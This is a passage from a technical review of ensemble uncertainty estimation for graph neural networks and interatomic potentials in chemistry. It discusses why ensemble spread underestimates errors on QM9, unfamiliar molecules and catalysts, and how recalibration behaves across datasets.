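The estimated spread still supports part of their argument. It is only an eighth of the ensemble's squared error of 0.131 eV², so the spread alone would have understated the typical error almost threefold. Separating shared error from variance between runs gives a between-run variance of $v^2\approx0.016/0.8=0.02$ eV², of which 0.004 eV² remains after averaging five networks. About 97% of the ensemble's squared error was therefore common to all members. This estimate doesn't depend on the learned variance, but it assumes that the single networks in the table were typical members.

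### Why smooth predictions agree

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for tasks that require a prediction for every node of a graph. Message passing tends to make neighbouring nodes similar. If all members also fit the labels at the training nodes, their predictions can't differ much at nodes close by. To make this precise, they measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the predictions $f_i$ and $f_j$ at connected nodes:

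$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\text{edges}}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

(This "energy" has nothing to do with the energy of a molecule.) The theorem makes two assumptions about the trained networks. Their average Dirichlet energy is at most $\rho$, and their mean squared error at each node in the training set $S$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Then $V$, the variance between training runs summed over all nodes, satisfies

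$$\lambda_\alpha V\le\alpha\varepsilon^2|S|+\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}\qquad\text{for every }\alpha>0$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest Dirichlet energy that any set of predictions could have while fitting the training labels to within $\varepsilon$. The number $\lambda_\alpha$ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Dividing by $\lambda_\alpha$ gives an upper limit on $V$, and we can choose the $\alpha$ that makes this limit lowest. If the networks fit the training labels exactly, the bound becomes

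$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

where $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, restricted to the nodes without labels.

Suppose there are three places along a road, and the training data give speeds of 50 and 52 km/h for the outer two. A prediction $x$ for the middle has a Dirichlet energy of $(x-50)^2+(52-x)^2$, which is lowest, at 2, when $x=51$. In this graph $\lambda_U=2$. If the networks' average Dirichlet energy is 4, the variance in the middle is at most $(4-2)/2=1$, so the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 1 km/h. With nine unmeasured places in a row, $\lambda_U$ falls to about 0.1, so the runs can disagree much more.

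The theorem doesn't prove that message-passing networks have a small $\rho$. Vieira and colleagues cite a result that a GCN's Dirichlet energy shrinks with every layer if its weights are small enough, which depends on training. Their explanation fits Chameleon, where connected nodes often have different labels, so good predictions can't be very smooth. The ensemble members disagreed more there than on the other regression datasets.

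The bound doesn't apply to QM9, because a molecule's energy or HOMO–LUMO gap is a property of the whole graph, not of a single node. We could treat all the molecules as one large graph with thousands of separate parts, but the theorem needs a labelled node in every part, and no atom in a test molecule has a label. Without a labelled node, smoothness doesn't limit how much networks can disagree. For example, if two networks sum atomic contributions, one could predict 0.1 eV more than the other for each of ethanol's nine atoms. Their Dirichlet energies would be identical, but their predictions for the molecule would be 0.9 eV apart. Smoothing may still make networks agree on whole molecules, but this theorem doesn't show that it does.

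### Why other QM9 ensembles disagree more

Busk and colleagues found a different pattern on QM9, where the spread was relatively large for the most uncertain molecules. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Vieira and colleagues | Busk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | atoms and bonds | atoms and distances up to 5 Å |
| Molecules | about 6,700 in all | 110,000 for training alone |
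| Target | HOMO–LUMO gap | atomisation energy |
| Recalibration | none | isotonic regression |
| Uncertainty examined | mainly averages over the test set | groups with similar uncertainty |

The last difference could explain much of the disagreement. In both experiments, the learned variance dominates for typical molecules. An average likelihood over the whole test set mostly reflects these molecules, so it could hide the spread's usefulness if the spread helps only for the few percent with the largest errors. Vieira and colleagues did not examine that group separately.

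The lack of 3D coordinates probably contributed too, because it causes errors that all members share. But networks without coordinates can still disagree considerably. In *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019), Scalia, Grambow and colleagues trained 15 bond-graph networks on 80% of QM9 to predict formation enthalpies. The mean absolute error was 1.04 kcal/mol for one network and 0.74 kcal/mol for the ensemble, a 29% reduction that would be impossible if all the networks made nearly the same errors. Part of the gain may come from the second output, which the single network lacked, but the gain is much larger than the 6% reduction in RMSE from Vieira and colleagues' ensemble.

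Training set size is a likely reason for this contrast. In Heid and colleagues' artificial data, variance between runs caused only 5–10% of the error with small training sets but 60–80% with large ones. The estimate for Vieira and colleagues' networks, about 14% of a member's squared error, is close to the small-set figure. With few training molecules, all members may lack the same information and make the same mistakes.

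The target could also matter. An atomisation energy is close to a sum of local contributions, while the gap depends on orbitals that can extend over the whole molecule. It's unclear how this difference would affect disagreement. Neither group trained the same network on both targets, or with and without coordinates, so their results can't separate these causes.

### Attempts to increase disagreement

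If random starts don't create enough disagreement, researchers can vary the training data. *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations* (2025) describes an ensemble of 25 networks that predict forces, each trained on a random 80% of the data. Structures with few similar examples should then cause more disagreement, because some members will have been trained on those examples and others won't. This is a plausible assumption behind the design, not a result.

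Scalia and colleagues found that 15 bootstrapped networks had a mean error of 0.89 kcal/mol, compared with 0.74 when every network trained on all the data. On molecules whose ring frameworks did not occur in training, the errors were 1.43 and 1.21 kcal/mol. The extra variety from bootstrapping didn't make up for the loss of training data, at least for accuracy. Busk and colleagues saw no improvement in calibration from bootstrapping either.

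Anchoring keeps all the data but pulls each network towards a different random point in parameter space. As Scalia and colleagues explain, the loss for member $i$ is

$$\mathcal L_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n-\mu_i(g_n)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\big\lVert\theta_i-\theta_i^{(0)}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_i$ are the member's parameters, $\theta_i^{(0)}$ is its random anchor and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Where the data determine the prediction, the first term keeps the members together. Elsewhere, the anchors can keep them apart. Scalia and colleagues left anchoring for future work.

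The loss can also reward disagreement directly, but this can backfire. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that, across nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, giving up some of the members' accuracy for more disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) gives a reason: rewarding disagreement also pushes members apart where they are already right. These experiments measured how well the ensembles classified, so they don't settle whether a slightly less accurate ensemble of energy models could still give better warnings of its errors.

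Mixing architectures should reveal errors specific to one design. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines 18 interatomic potentials that cover many elements, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. In a test on tungsten, a smaller potential was trained on the large models' predictions for structures where their disagreement was low, and on DFT labels where it was high. This potential was nearly identical to one trained only on DFT. The result is encouraging, but the 18 models differ in accuracy as well as architecture, so it doesn't show how much mixing architectures contributed.

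Lamb and Paige varied the weights of a single network instead. They concluded that uncertainty is worth including in the message-passing layers as well as in the readout, because the most accurate methods included it in both. Their most direct comparison, which used dropout (repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off), was less favourable. Applying dropout to the whole network instead of only the readout slightly reduced accuracy and increased the miscalibration area from 0.146 to 0.166, though it helped somewhat in a search for molecules with large dipole moments.

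Ensembles can disagree too little even without message passing. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied carbon with ordinary feed-forward networks, which compute each atom's energy from a fixed description of its surroundings. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: bootstrapping, random initialization, dropout, and saving copies of one network at different stages of training. Outside the training data, the spread often levelled off or fell while the errors grew, and smoothing by message passing can't be the cause because these networks don't pass messages.

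### How training data change the balance

Tolloso and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the balance between spread and learned variance depends on training data. Their ensembles mentioned earlier trained on 50,000 DFT energies and then on 5,000 energies from coupled cluster, a more accurate method. Tolloso and colleagues also trained ensembles on the 5,000 coupled-cluster energies alone. Each ensemble had ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, all using MACE, which takes 3D coordinates as input. The researchers took the molecules from ANI-1x and ran the whole experiment on five splits of the data.

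In one set of tests, the networks were trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's shapes. On new shapes from this half, the median ratio of spread to learned variance was 0.39 with coupled-cluster data alone, 0.53 with DFT data alone and 0.59 with both. The ratio rose with the amount of data, which fits the explanation based on dataset size. But the type of label and the length of training also changed, so these tests don't isolate the effect of dataset size.

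The ratio rose to 0.58, 0.70 and 0.91, respectively, for moderately high-energy shapes, but fell to 0.51, 0.53 and 0.72 for the highest-energy ones. Even with these networks, the spread was usually the smaller part of the total variance.

A small spread can still rank molecules well, however. Tolloso and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation of each part with the squared error:

| Test structures | Learned variance, coupled cluster only | Spread, coupled cluster only | Learned variance, DFT first | Spread, DFT first |
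|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes of familiar molecules | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| New molecules | 0.402 | 0.370 | 0.490 | 0.501 |
| Low-energy shapes | 0.310 | 0.255 | 0.420 | 0.449 |
| High-energy shapes | 0.533 | 0.445 | 0.626 | 0.589 |

Without the DFT data, the learned variance ranked the errors better than the spread did in all four tests, but with the DFT data, the spread did slightly better in three. The total variance had the highest correlation with the errors in every test, between 0.315 and 0.640, so the spread and the learned variance each added some information to the other. The higher correlations after DFT training are hard to interpret because the errors also changed.

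The improvement must come mainly from the DFT stage. Tolloso and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best validation score, and the ensembles trained on DFT first reached that score after only one to three passes through the coupled-cluster data. Longer training on those 5,000 energies made the learned variance far too small on new structures, while the spread stayed comparatively stable relative to the error. The spread can therefore limit the damage when the learned variance becomes unreliable, which a test on only well-behaved molecules wouldn't show.

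They also tested whether the uncertainties help choose new training data. From 2,500 high-energy structures, they selected 500 either at random or by the largest learned variance, spread or total variance, and then continued training. After DFT training, all three measures lowered the RMSE by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom more than random selection did, from a starting error of about 59 meV per atom, with no clear difference between them. Without DFT training, their advantage over random selection was 0.8 to 1.6 meV per atom. Selecting by spread worked best in that case, even though the spread had the lowest rank correlation on those structures.

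## Does the spread grow as fast as the error on unfamiliar molecules?

The high-energy shapes in Tolloso and colleagues' tests were only mildly unfamiliar, because the networks had trained on other shapes of the same molecules. Someone screening new compounds may go much further from the training data. Errors there can be many times larger, and no reference energies exist to reveal them, so a warning from the spread would be most valuable there.

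### Five ways to be unfamiliar

A molecule can differ from the training data in several ways. These are examples for a network trained on QM9:

| Kind of unfamiliarity | Example |
|---|---|
| New element | SiCl₄, because QM9 contains neither silicon nor chlorine |
| New scaffold or functional group | a hydroperoxide, or a ring framework absent from training |
| Larger size | octadecane, with 18 carbons, while QM9 stops at nine heavy atoms |
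| Distorted geometry | ethane with a stretched carbon–carbon bond, while all QM9 geometries are at energy minima |
| Extreme property value | a molecule with a larger dipole moment than any in training |

A molecule can be unfamiliar in several ways at once, and an unfamiliar molecule can still be easy to predict. Octadecane is a longer chain of the same CH₂ groups found in octane, so a network that sums atomic contributions may predict its energy well. A low spread for such a molecule isn't necessarily a mistake.

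### Detection and tracking

*Detection* means the spread is higher for unfamiliar molecules than for familiar ones. *Tracking* means the spread rises in proportion to the error, so a correction fitted to familiar molecules still gives uncertainties of the right size for unfamiliar ones.

The spread can pass the test of detection and fail the test of tracking because different things determine the spread and the shared error. How far the members drift apart outside the training data depends on their random starts and on the design of the network. How far their average is from the DFT energy depends on chemistry that the training data don't contain. Here is an imaginary ensemble of five, with $v$ as the standard deviation between training runs and $b$ as the shared error:

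| Molecule | $v$ (eV) | $b$ (eV) | Typical error of the ensemble (eV) | Error ÷ $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.05 | 1 | 1.0 | 20 |

The spread increases with the error across the three molecules, but much more slowly. A correction fitted to the familiar molecule would give the last one an uncertainty of about 0.055 eV, while its typical error is 1 eV.

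Detection is also much easier to test, because it requires no reference energies. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 means detection is no better than chance.

Uncertainty can even fail to detect unfamiliar molecules. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* reports how well the epistemic uncertainty of a single evidential network, rather than an ensemble, detected molecules with new scaffolds. The AUROC was 0.603 for molecules tested against the enzyme CDK2 but only 0.445 for those tested against BACE, where new scaffolds tended to get lower uncertainties than familiar ones. The paper suggests that the new molecules belonged to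 uniform families, while the familiar ones included close relatives with very different potencies. A simpler explanation may be that many of the "new" molecules were also in the training set. The network trained on a random split and the new molecules came from a separate scaffold split, so this overlap would occur if both splits divided the same dataset.

### Sixty-four heads on one network

Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, tested SchNet on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Their ensemble is "shallow" because its members share every layer except the last, which has 64 output heads that each predict the total energy. The likelihood loss includes the variance of the 64 predictions. Sharing layers keeps the amount of computation close to that of one network, but an error in the shared layers affects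 all the heads.

After training the network on QM9, they first changed the carbon–carbon bond length in ethane, cyanogen, acetonitrile and glyoxal. The variance was lowest near the normal bond length and rose as the bond became longer or shorter.

New elements had a much larger effect. Replacing the fluorine in CF₄ with chlorine raised the variance from 0.098 to 62, and replacing the carbon in CH₄ with silicon raised it from 0.093 to 2.7. The variance for SiCl₄ was 56. The table gives no units, so only the ratios are informative.

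These increases are probably a poor measure of the size of the error. Training on QM9 never adjusts SchNet's initial features for silicon and chlorine, so the heads receive arbitrary input for these elements. The variance for HCl was 3.2. If every chlorine atom shifts a given head's prediction by the same amount, four of them give four times the deviation and 16 times the variance, or about 51. This is close to the values for CCl₄ and SiCl₄, so the variance may mainly reflect the number of chlorine atoms. A user could also detect new elements without an ensemble, by checking the molecule's formula against the elements in the training data.

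Larger molecules are a harder test because they contain no new elements. For alkanes, the variance stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 from methane to octane, rose to 0.16 for decane and 0.62 for dodecane, then fluctuated between 0.45 and 0.89 up to octadecane. Alcohols behaved similarly, with a variance of 0.09 for octanol and 0.70 for octadecanol. The heads disagreed more on molecules larger than those in QM9, and molecular size alone can't explain this, because octane has five times as many atoms as methane and about the same variance.

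For none of these molecules did Vinchurkar and colleagues report the error. They compared variance with error only on two other datasets. One was OC20, a collection of calculations on molecules attached to catalyst surfaces, where they fine-tuned the last layer on intermetallic surfaces. The other consisted of gold structures, where they fine-tuned the network on ordered crystals:

| Test | Variance | Error |
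|---|---|---|
| QM9: stretched or compressed bonds | rose | not reported |
| QM9: silicon and chlorine | rose 15- to 630-fold | not reported |
| QM9: chains of 10 to 18 carbons | rose up to about 10-fold | not reported |
| OC20: non-metal surfaces | rose | rose |
| OC20: intermetallic surfaces, compressed or expanded | hardly changed | rose |
| Gold: disordered clusters | fell slightly | rose |
| Silver instead of gold | rose about 2,800-fold | not reported |

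The largest increases in variance come from tests that didn't report errors, and in two of the three comparisons that did, the variance did not rise. The result for compressed and expanded surfaces is uncertain. The error there is the difference between the predicted and actual energy, and it isn't clear whether the researchers recalculated the actual energy at each volume. If they didn't, the difference would grow even for a perfect network, because distorting a solid raises its energy.

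The spread failed more clearly on the disordered gold clusters, where the network was less accurate than on the crystals but its heads disagreed slightly less. Vinchurkar and colleagues suggest that small regions of the clusters resemble ordered crystals, which would explain the agreement.

### Property values outside the training range

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, measured how much larger errors become on QM9 molecules with rare property values. They estimated how common each value of a property is and held out the molecules with the rarest values, which lie in the two tails of the distribution. They did this for eight QM9 properties and two properties of another dataset, and tested 15 kinds of model. Even the best had an average error three times as large on the held-out molecules as on ordinary test molecules.

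The increase was larger for typical models. Dividing the average RMSE on the tails by the average RMSE on ordinary test molecules gives these ratios:

| QM9 property | Models with 3D coordinates | Models with bond graphs only |
|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Dipole moment | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Electronic spatial extent | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Heat capacity | 7.3 | 6.4 |

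Models with 3D coordinates had lower errors than bond-graph models on the tails of all five properties. Their advantage on ordinary molecules was sometimes greater still, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a model is bad.

The predictions of the models that did poorly levelled off near the edge of the training range, so a plot of predicted against true values was S-shaped. In an ensemble, this could produce large errors with little spread. Suppose the largest dipole moment in training is 6 debye, and all five members predict about 6 for a molecule whose true value is 10. The spread is then close to zero, and the error is about 4 debye. Antoniuk and colleagues measured accuracy but not uncertainty, so their results don't show how often this happens.

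In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split QM9 the same way. They took a network already trained on energies and forces from large datasets and fine-tuned it for each property. Compared with training from scratch, this lowered the error by 17.8% on ordinary test molecules but by only 5.6% on the tails, so the ratio of tail error to ordinary error rose by roughly 15%. For an ensemble, this would make recalibration on familiar molecules riskier, because the scaling factor would shrink with the familiar errors while the unfamiliar errors stayed nearly as large.

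When Zhang and colleagues kept training the network on energies and forces during fine-tuning, the two errors fell by 17.3% and 17.1%. Because these percentages are nearly equal, the ratio between the errors barely changed and the tails remain much harder to predict, although Zhang and colleagues say that this training closes the generalisation gap. This study, too, evaluated accuracy and not uncertainty.

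*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) evaluates both accuracy and uncertainty for solid materials, using 1,375 out-of-distribution tasks from six datasets. According to the paper, earlier materials benchmarks had not assessed the two together.

### Graphene catalysts

A study of catalysts gives both spread and error for very different kinds of material. Hill, Ruiz-Escudero and Montemore (2026), in *Few-Shot Ensemble Learning for Catalysis and Application to Trimetallics for Oxygen Reduction*, combined publicly available networks with different architectures, including SchNet and PaiNN, that had all trained on the same catalysis data. The networks predict adsorption energies, which measure how strongly a molecule or atom binds to a surface. Most of the training surfaces were metallic, so graphene sheets with single metal atoms were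 far outside the training data. The results before any correction were:

| Test set | RMSE (eV) | Average spread (eV) | RMSE ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OH on alloys of two metals | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.1 |
| Hydrogen on single-atom alloys | 0.176 | 0.113 | 1.6 |
| Graphene single-atom catalysts | 2.061 | 0.832 | 2.5 |

The spread was six to seven times as high on the graphene catalysts as on the alloys, which clearly set them apart. It did not track the error, though. The two alloy sets had almost the same spread, but the error was three times as large on one as on the other. Scaling the spread by a factor fitted to the hydrogen data would still leave the uncertainties for OH about 2.6 times too small.

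For OH, most of the error that the spread did not reflect was a shared offset. The test energies came from a different DFT set-up than the training energies, and most of the networks erred in the same direction. Hill and colleagues corrected each network by subtracting its average error on five DFT calculations, which reduced the RMSE of the full five-network ensemble from 0.505 to 0.148 eV. The scatter around the best straight line hardly changed (0.140 eV before, 0.134 eV after). The spread was thus about as large as the scatter but did not reflect the offset. After the correction, the uncertainties were well calibrated on average, with a miscalibration area of 0.039.

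Hill and colleagues propose using the average spread to decide whether an ensemble is reliable for a new kind of material. This would have worked for graphene, but there were only three test sets, and the OH set shows that the error can be large even when the spread is low. They also say that the spread correctly predicted a higher R² for OH than for hydrogen, but the spread was slightly higher for OH, which would suggest a lower R². The graphene spread comes from only four networks. The researchers left out a fifth, DimeNet++, because its predictions for graphene were unphysically large. Including it would have made the spread even larger.

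### When the members agree on a wrong value

Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, looked directly for cases where an ensemble's predictions are wrong but their spread is small. Their simplest test used a pair of atoms whose energy depends only on the distance between them. Eight small networks learned the energy curve from ten points roughly between 0.35 and 0.45 nm. Outside this range, all eight deviated from the true curve in a similar way.

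The direction of the error depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. At long distances, the predicted energies were too low with tanh and sigmoid and too high with ReLU and CELU. When each neuron received a randomly chosen activation function, the networks disagreed more at long distances, as they should, but they still shared an error at short distances.

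Kahle and Zipoli then trained ensembles of eight on three realistic systems and compared the spread of each force component with its error. For each system they found the number by which one must multiply the spread to exceed 90% of the errors. With correct uncertainties and normally distributed errors, this multiplier would be 1.64:

| System | Training data | Test data | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
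| Aluminium surface | 300 to 1,000 K | 300 to 1,500 K | 14 |
| Liquid water | the 300 configurations of lowest energy | 900 of higher energy | 7.7 |
| Benzene | the 250 configurations of lowest energy | 1,250 of higher energy | 1.4 |

For aluminium and water, the errors were generally about ten times the spread. Some forces in water had no spread but still had errors. Selecting high-spread aluminium forces at 1,500 K was hardly better than selecting at random, though selecting by spread helped somewhat for water and benzene. Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the shortfall for aluminium, because the test data included temperatures that the training data covered.

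For benzene, the spread was about the right size. This ensemble used NequIP, a message-passing network, while the other two ensembles used DeePMD, which doesn't pass messages. This doesn't show that message passing was the reason, because the ensembles also modeled different systems, and benzene is a single small molecule that was unfamiliar only in its distortions.

Other message-passing ensembles have given unreliable uncertainty estimates. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023), Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues trained ensembles of equivariant networks on liquid silicon, then tested them on the liquid at various temperatures, on crystals with and without defects, and on surfaces. The uncertainties were generally too small and predicted the size of the errors poorly.

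In the carbon ensembles of Kurniawan and colleagues, the spread often levelled off or fell as the errors grew, and the ensembles failed in different ways on different crystals. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal spacing between atoms. As the researchers compressed or stretched these crystals, the spread at first rose, but more slowly than the error. When they stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened when it should have risen, and most DFT energies were more than one standard deviation from the prediction. Each ensemble had 100 members, so sampling noise can't explain these failures.

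SchNet, trained on the same data, was also overconfident outside the training range, and its spread levelled off in some cases. The researchers suspected that the tanh function in their own networks was the cause. Its output stays between −1 and 1, so very unusual inputs might all give nearly the same result. However, the outputs were also at these limits near the normal spacing, where the networks worked well, so the cause remains unknown.

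The networks can agree on a wrong value even in less extreme cases. Mehdi and colleagues also tested whether the spread of their four networks could separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. They called a prediction reliable if its error was below 1.64 kcal/mol (0.07 eV), as 60% were. They then used the median spread as the dividing line, which classified 57.6% of the molecules correctly. We calculate from these figures that about 32% of the molecules in the low-spread half had errors above the limit, compared with 48% in the high-spread half, so a low spread made a large error only about a third less likely.

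### Ranking unfamiliar molecules by error

A spread that is too small everywhere might still show which unfamiliar predictions are worst, and *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) found that it often does. Across three datasets, ensembles ranked predictions outside the training data consistently well, and the single-network methods it tested did not consistently beat them. This is compatible with the evidence of overconfidence, because scaling every spread by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

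The ranking can also reverse. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) attached shallow ensembles to two message-passing networks, MACE-MP-0 and MACE-MPA-0, and trained only the added parts, using large databases of materials. They then tested the uncertainties on seven unfamiliar datasets of adsorption energies. With MACE-MP-0 and the smaller database, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was negative on four of the seven, so someone who recalculated the most uncertain predictions there would tend to choose the more accurate ones. With MACE-MPA-0 and the larger database, the correlation was negative on only one, which contained medium-sized organic molecules.

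A good ranking on a random test set of familiar materials did not mean a good ranking on new chemistry. On the familiar materials, the combination that failed on four datasets had a rank correlation of 0.637, while the one that failed on a single dataset had only 0.405, so relying on this test would have led to the wrong choice. The comparison isn't exact, because the test on familiar materials used energies per atom instead of adsorption energies.

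The sizes of the uncertainties also became less accurate. On familiar materials, the shallow ensembles had miscalibration areas between 0.005 and 0.086 after conformal recalibration. On the adsorption datasets, some of the methods that Schmid and colleagues tested had average miscalibration areas above 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5.

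## Does a calibration hold when the molecules change?

Busk and colleagues conclude that their ensemble's uncertainties are well calibrated both inside and outside the training distribution. The claim about calibration outside it is surprising, because in most tests on unfamiliar molecules, ensemble spread grew more slowly than the error. They tested the claim by training on one of two datasets, QM9 or PC9, and testing on the other. The stated uncertainties matched the errors on average, but this depended on the data used for recalibration.

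### From QM9 to PC9 and back

Busk and colleagues compared text identifiers and found that 21,777 QM9 entries correspond to 21,619 PC9 entries. The numbers differ because several entries can share an identifier. In the first experiment, they trained five networks on the molecules found only in QM9, recalibrated the ensemble on the molecules common to both datasets and tested it on the molecules found only in PC9. In the second, they swapped the datasets.

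Because of PC9's smaller basis set, even a perfect copy of QM9's calculations would be wrong on PC9. To compensate, Busk and colleagues fitted a straight line between the predicted and the PC9 energies of the common molecules, with a method that limits the influence of extreme errors:

$$E_{\text{PC9}}\approx1.0038\,E_{\text{predicted}}+1.1428\ \text{eV}$$

At −76 eV, roughly the average atomisation energy in QM9, this raises the prediction by 0.85 eV. That agrees with Glavatskikh and colleagues, who found that the differences between the two datasets' energies peaked near 20 kcal/mol (0.87 eV). In the other direction, the slope is 0.9994 and the intercept −0.6830 eV.

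| | QM9 to PC9 | PC9 to QM9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training molecules | 112,108 | 77,615 |
| Calibration molecules | 21,777 | 21,619 |
| Test molecules | 77,615 | 112,108 |
| Mean absolute error (eV) | 0.419 | 0.117 |
| RMSE (eV) | 0.741 | 0.174 |
| Root mean squared uncertainty (eV) | 0.744 | 0.178 |
| Average scaling factor | 135 | 6.2 |
| ENCE | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Dispersion (CV) | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The mean error on PC9 is about 40 times the 0.010 eV that an ensemble trained on QM9 reached on a random split. Training on PC9 and predicting QM9 is easier, probably because PC9 covers more kinds of functional group. In both directions, the root mean squared uncertainty is within 3% of the RMSE, a closer match than on any of the random splits.

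### The lowest ENCE with the least informative uncertainties

These two ENCE values are the lowest in the paper, but the uncertainties rank the errors only weakly. From QM9 to PC9, the confidence curve falls as the most uncertain molecules are removed, then flattens because the remaining uncertainties hardly differ. From PC9 to QM9, the curve is less steep than in the other experiments.

A low ENCE doesn't require a good ranking, because predicting the same uncertainty of 0.741 eV for every PC9 test molecule would also give an ENCE close to zero. The larger test sets also lower the ENCE. With ten bins and normally distributed errors, chance alone would contribute about 0.006 here, compared with 0.015 to 0.019 on the random splits.

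We can use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) to estimate how much the differences between uncertainties are worth. If every molecule had the same uncertainty, equal to the RMSE, the NLL would be $\ln(\text{RMSE})+\frac12\ln 2\pi+\frac12$. Subtracting the reported value gives the benefit of stating a different uncertainty for each molecule:

| Experiment (energy E) | NLL with constant uncertainty | Reported NLL | Benefit |
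|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, random split | −1.96 | −3.08 | 1.12 |
| PC9, random split | −1.05 | −2.60 | 1.54 |
| QM9 to PC9 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| PC9 to QM9 | −0.33 | −0.54 | 0.21 |

The uncertainties are still informative after the change of dataset, but much less so than on random splits.

Quantile calibration was also poor from QM9 to PC9. The sum of squared gaps between predicted and observed quantiles was 0.41, compared with about 0.1 on random splits and 0.02 from PC9 to QM9. Busk and colleagues attribute this to errors that don't follow a normal distribution. A user could therefore trust the average size of these uncertainties but not the percentiles calculated from them.

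### What did the calibration errors already contain?

An average factor of 135 means that the raw uncertainties were about 12 times too small. Recalibration could correct this only if the errors on the calibration molecules were already far larger than usual. Busk and colleagues don't specify which dataset's energies they used to calculate these errors, or whether they calculated them before or after the linear correction. We can check the possibilities against the published numbers.

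If they compared the QM9-trained ensemble with QM9 energies, the common molecules would resemble an ordinary held-out set, for which the average factor was 0.31. The common molecules aren't a random sample of QM9, but that could hardly explain a factor more than 400 times as large.

Uncorrected energies from the other dataset don't explain the recalibrated uncertainties either. The correction from PC9 to QM9 lowers every prediction by 0.6 to 0.7 eV. Without it, nearly every calibration error would be about that large, and so would the recalibrated uncertainties, but the root mean square of those uncertainties is only 0.178 eV.

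The most likely explanation is that the calibration errors came from the other dataset's energies after the correction. A straight line removes the average difference between the datasets but leaves considerable scatter, as Glavatskikh and colleagues' mean errors for SchNet show:

| Training data | Random split of the same dataset (eV) | Common molecules, other dataset's energies (eV) | Molecules only in the other dataset (eV) |
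|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| PC9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The middle column includes the correction. Most of the common molecules were probably in SchNet's training set, so their error must come mainly from differences between the datasets rather than from unfamiliar chemistry. These differences include the basis set and mismatched structures, because one identifier can cover different conformations or tautomers (forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom).

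When the ensemble is trained on PC9 and tested on QM9, its errors on molecules common to both datasets are almost as large as on the new ones. A calibration set with such errors would already contain most of the shift. When it is trained on QM9 and tested on PC9, its errors are three times as large on the new molecules as on the common ones, so the mismatch between the datasets can't fully explain them. The raw uncertainties probably also increased on the new molecules, which would be evidence that they respond to unfamiliar chemistry. This remains an inference, partly because Busk and colleagues excluded the common molecules from training.

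### What an ordinary calibration would have done

Someone who had only QM9 energies would have recalibrated with a factor of about 0.3. On PC9, the resulting uncertainties would have been too small by roughly

$$\sqrt{135/0.3}\approx21$$

The root mean squared uncertainty would have been about 0.035 eV, which is within chemical accuracy, while the RMSE was 0.741 eV. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines average factors from separately trained ensembles. The factors also varied widely between molecules on the random split. For the change from PC9 to QM9, the same calculation gives uncertainties about 4.6 times too small.

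Even the calibration on common molecules could have been wrong for particular kinds of molecule. The common molecules are all in QM9, so they include no hydroperoxides. Glavatskikh and colleagues found that a QM9-trained SchNet had a mean error of 45.4 kcal/mol (2.0 eV) on PC9's 717 hydroperoxides, but only 2.8 kcal/mol (0.12 eV) on 819 hemiacetals, another group absent from QM9. The ensemble would need to give these two groups very different uncertainties, and Busk and colleagues didn't test whether it did. A low ENCE supports only what Pernot calls consistency, not adaptivity.

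### Recalibrating on familiar data only

In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) isolated the effect of the calibration set by changing the calibration molecules while keeping the model and the pool of new-scaffold molecules fixed. They predicted lipophilicity with decision trees, not neural networks. Conformal intervals meant to cover 90% of the true values covered 84.1% when the calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training data. With new scaffolds in the calibration set, coverage was 90.4% and the intervals were 15% wider. In a second task, predicting whether molecules enter the brain, coverage exceeded 90% with either calibration set, so the shift doesn't always cause undercoverage.

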